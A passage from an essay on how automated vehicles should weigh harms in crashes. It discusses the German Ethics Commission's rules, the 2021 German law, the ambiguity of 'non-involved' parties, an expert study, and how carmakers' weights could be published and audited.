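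The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. The words "in equal measure" make its condition quite strict. Suppose there are as many pedestrians as car occupants, and each person's yearly risk of death is now 40 in a million. One rule would lower that risk to 20 in a million for everyone, and another would lower it to 5 for occupants and 30 for pedestrians. The second rule would prevent more deaths and make everyone safer, but only the first meets the condition.

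The answer also depends on what the rule is compared with. Comparing it with other rules the same car could follow is fairer than comparing it with human drivers today. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, almost any crash rule will leave pedestrians better off than they are now, and a carmaker could use this to justify driving onto the pavement whenever that lowers the total harm. But the safety gain comes mostly from better driving, which the company could provide without that rule. Compared with an otherwise identical car that always brakes, a car that follows the rule makes pavements more dangerous. Someone who walks but never rides in a car gets little in return, and so has good grounds to reject the rule.

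### The German rules

The German Commission had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published 20 ethical rules, mainly for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. Three of the rules concern how a car should weigh harms.

Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. But damage to property can lead to injuries later, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. The Commission recognised this problem but kept the rule because a car can follow it with current technology and it should reduce harm in most accidents.

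Under Rule 8, nobody can write an ethically unquestionable program for a choice between one life and another, because the decision depends on the actual situation. German criminal lawyers have long discussed such choices. In 1951, Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a full passenger train, killing three workers. The lawyers asked whether to punish the official afterwards. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. The Commission warns against turning such judgements, which may excuse one person in hindsight for acting under pressure, into general rules for software.

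Rule 9 is the most relevant rule for the weights. It strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, which conflicts with the strong preference for the young in the Moral Machine. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

These last two provisions seem to conflict. The Commission distinguishes between a rule written before anyone knows who will be hurt and a decision to sacrifice particular people. It refers to a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. The distinction is somewhat persuasive, since every speed limit also affects who will die without anyone choosing a victim. But the car eventually applies its rule to three particular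 people on the road and one on the pavement, and it makes little difference to the person on the pavement that the engineer didn't know who he would be.

The Commission's members did not fully agree. Their report rejects killing one person to save several, but suggests that a different answer may be right if several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved. They recommended studying this further. A carmaker can therefore rely on the Commission for the ban on using personal characteristics, but much less for how to weigh the number of people at risk.

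Germany put some of this into law in July 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. When harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must reportedly give human life the highest priority, and when lives are at risk either way, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics. According to the Bundestag committee that recommended the bill, the law would first allow such vehicles in defined operating areas. It was therefore written for driverless shuttles, taxis and similar vehicles, not for a Level 3 car with a driver.

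A ban on using personal characteristics leaves most of the calculation undecided, including how a 10 per cent risk of death compares with a 60 per cent risk of a broken leg, and how much more protection a bystander deserves. Such comparisons will also be more common than choices between lives. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that accident software will usually be used to avoid or reduce damage and injuries, and that true dilemmas will be exceptional.

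### Who counts as uninvolved

Rule 9 ends with the requirement that people involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This could decide the oncoming-car case, but only once someone has defined "non-involved". The term could mean people who are not using a motor vehicle, people who did not cause this emergency, or people who were safe until the car swerved. The table applies each meaning.

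| Person at risk | Not using a motor vehicle | Did not cause the emergency | Safe until the car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement | Uninvolved | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the opposite lane | Involved | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Occupant of the automated car | Involved | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Driver who crossed the line | Involved | Involved | Involved |

If "uninvolved" means not using a motor vehicle, the rule forbids the car to mount the pavement but allows it to swerve into the opposite lane. If it means not having caused the emergency, the rule doesn't determine what the car should do, because every manoeuvre endangers someone uninvolved, and even braking endangers the occupant. If it means having been safe until the car swerved, the rule allows only braking.

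The Commission's phrase about generating mobility risks fits the first meaning best, because everyone who travels by car helps to create the general danger of traffic. But that meaning gives the driver in the opposite lane no special protection, even though he was keeping to his own lane. It also doesn't help in von Ungern-Sternberg's case, where all four people are on foot. Cyclists are hard to place too, because they take part in traffic and can injure pedestrians but create far less danger than cars.

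The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adds that the car's user has no duty to sacrifice her own life, and that her safety does not automatically rank below that of innocent people. In the same passage, it repeats that people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Together, these statements suggest that the car may protect its occupant, but not by driving at a pedestrian on the pavement. They do not specify how large a risk to the pedestrian counts as a sacrifice.

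### European guidance and the judgement of experts

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a European Commission expert group approached crash dilemmas in 2020 through the distribution of risk and shared ethical principles. With data on risk distribution, a regulator can examine how a fleet shares out danger over millions of kilometres without waiting for a rare crash. The regulator still needs a standard for a fair share. The weights would differ depending on whether that standard is equal risk per person, equal risk per kilometre or less risk for people who endanger nobody.

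Suryana and colleagues criticise such guidance for concentrating on unavoidable crashes and leaving out everyday conflicts. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and the environment.

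The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. Some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its software would obey the law, but only one, a specialist in automated-vehicle law, said explicitly that it should. Several others thought it should overtake, since following for a long time could put pressure on the cyclist and lead frustrated drivers to take risks.

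The experts consistently put safety first and treated traffic law as something other reasons could override. But one expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and another cited it as a reason to overtake. Agreeing that safety comes first is therefore not enough to set a weight, because people can still disagree about whose safety is at stake and how far ahead to look.

The study covers a routine situation in which nobody has to get hurt, so its results do not carry over directly to one where harm is unavoidable. The experts were asked what the car would do, and they gave opinions about what it should do along the way. Because the study included 18 people, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, it is better for finding reasons than for measuring how many experts hold them. A carmaker can use the list of reasons to check that a scoring rule has not left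 out something important, but expertise in automated vehicles does not entitle these 18 people to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear.

### Publishing, debating and auditing the weights

If reasonable people still disagree after considering the principles, a fair procedure such as a vote can give the losing side a reason to accept the result without agreeing with it. But a meeting dominated by motorists could vote to give pedestrians half the weight of drivers, so it makes sense to use principles to exclude some weights first. Any acceptable set of weights would ignore personal characteristics and count people outside the car at least as much as those inside. A public process could then choose among the remaining weights, for example by deciding whether a bystander's risk should count the same as an occupant's or one and a half times as much.

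To justify the weights, the carmaker must first publish them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asks that guidance on programming these cars be as transparent as possible, communicated in public and reviewed by a suitable independent body. A list of weights would mean little to most people, since the same number can have very different effects in different formulas, so the carmaker should also publish what the car would do in a few dozen standard cases. For the oncoming-car case, it could state how high the pedestrian's risk may be before the car rules out driving onto the pavement.

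The public discussion could use the same cases. Awad and colleagues hope that their survey will encourage governments to hold inclusive consultations. A few hundred people chosen by lot could hear evidence for several days and consider things that a visitor to a website cannot, including how often the car misjudges a risk. The group should include people who walk, cycle or use a wheelchair and seldom travel by car, because a swerve would endanger them and they might otherwise have little say.

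An auditor then has to check that cars follow the published rule. The simplest method is to run the same simulated emergency twice and change only one feature. If the car chooses a different manoeuvre when the rider wears a helmet or the pedestrian is 50 years older, the software is using that feature, whether or not the published weights include it. The effect could be indirect, since a car with no field for age may still estimate that a slow-moving pedestrian would suffer a worse injury.

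Real no-win scenarios will be too rare for an auditor to judge the weights by their outcomes, but ordinary driving provides much more data. If a fleet leaves less room when passing cyclists than when passing lorries, this will show up within weeks, and it will affect far more people than the rule for swerving. The Commission also wanted an independent public agency to learn systematically from accidents. Such an agency could collect cases from every manufacturer, so that a fault found in one company's cars leads to a change in all of them.
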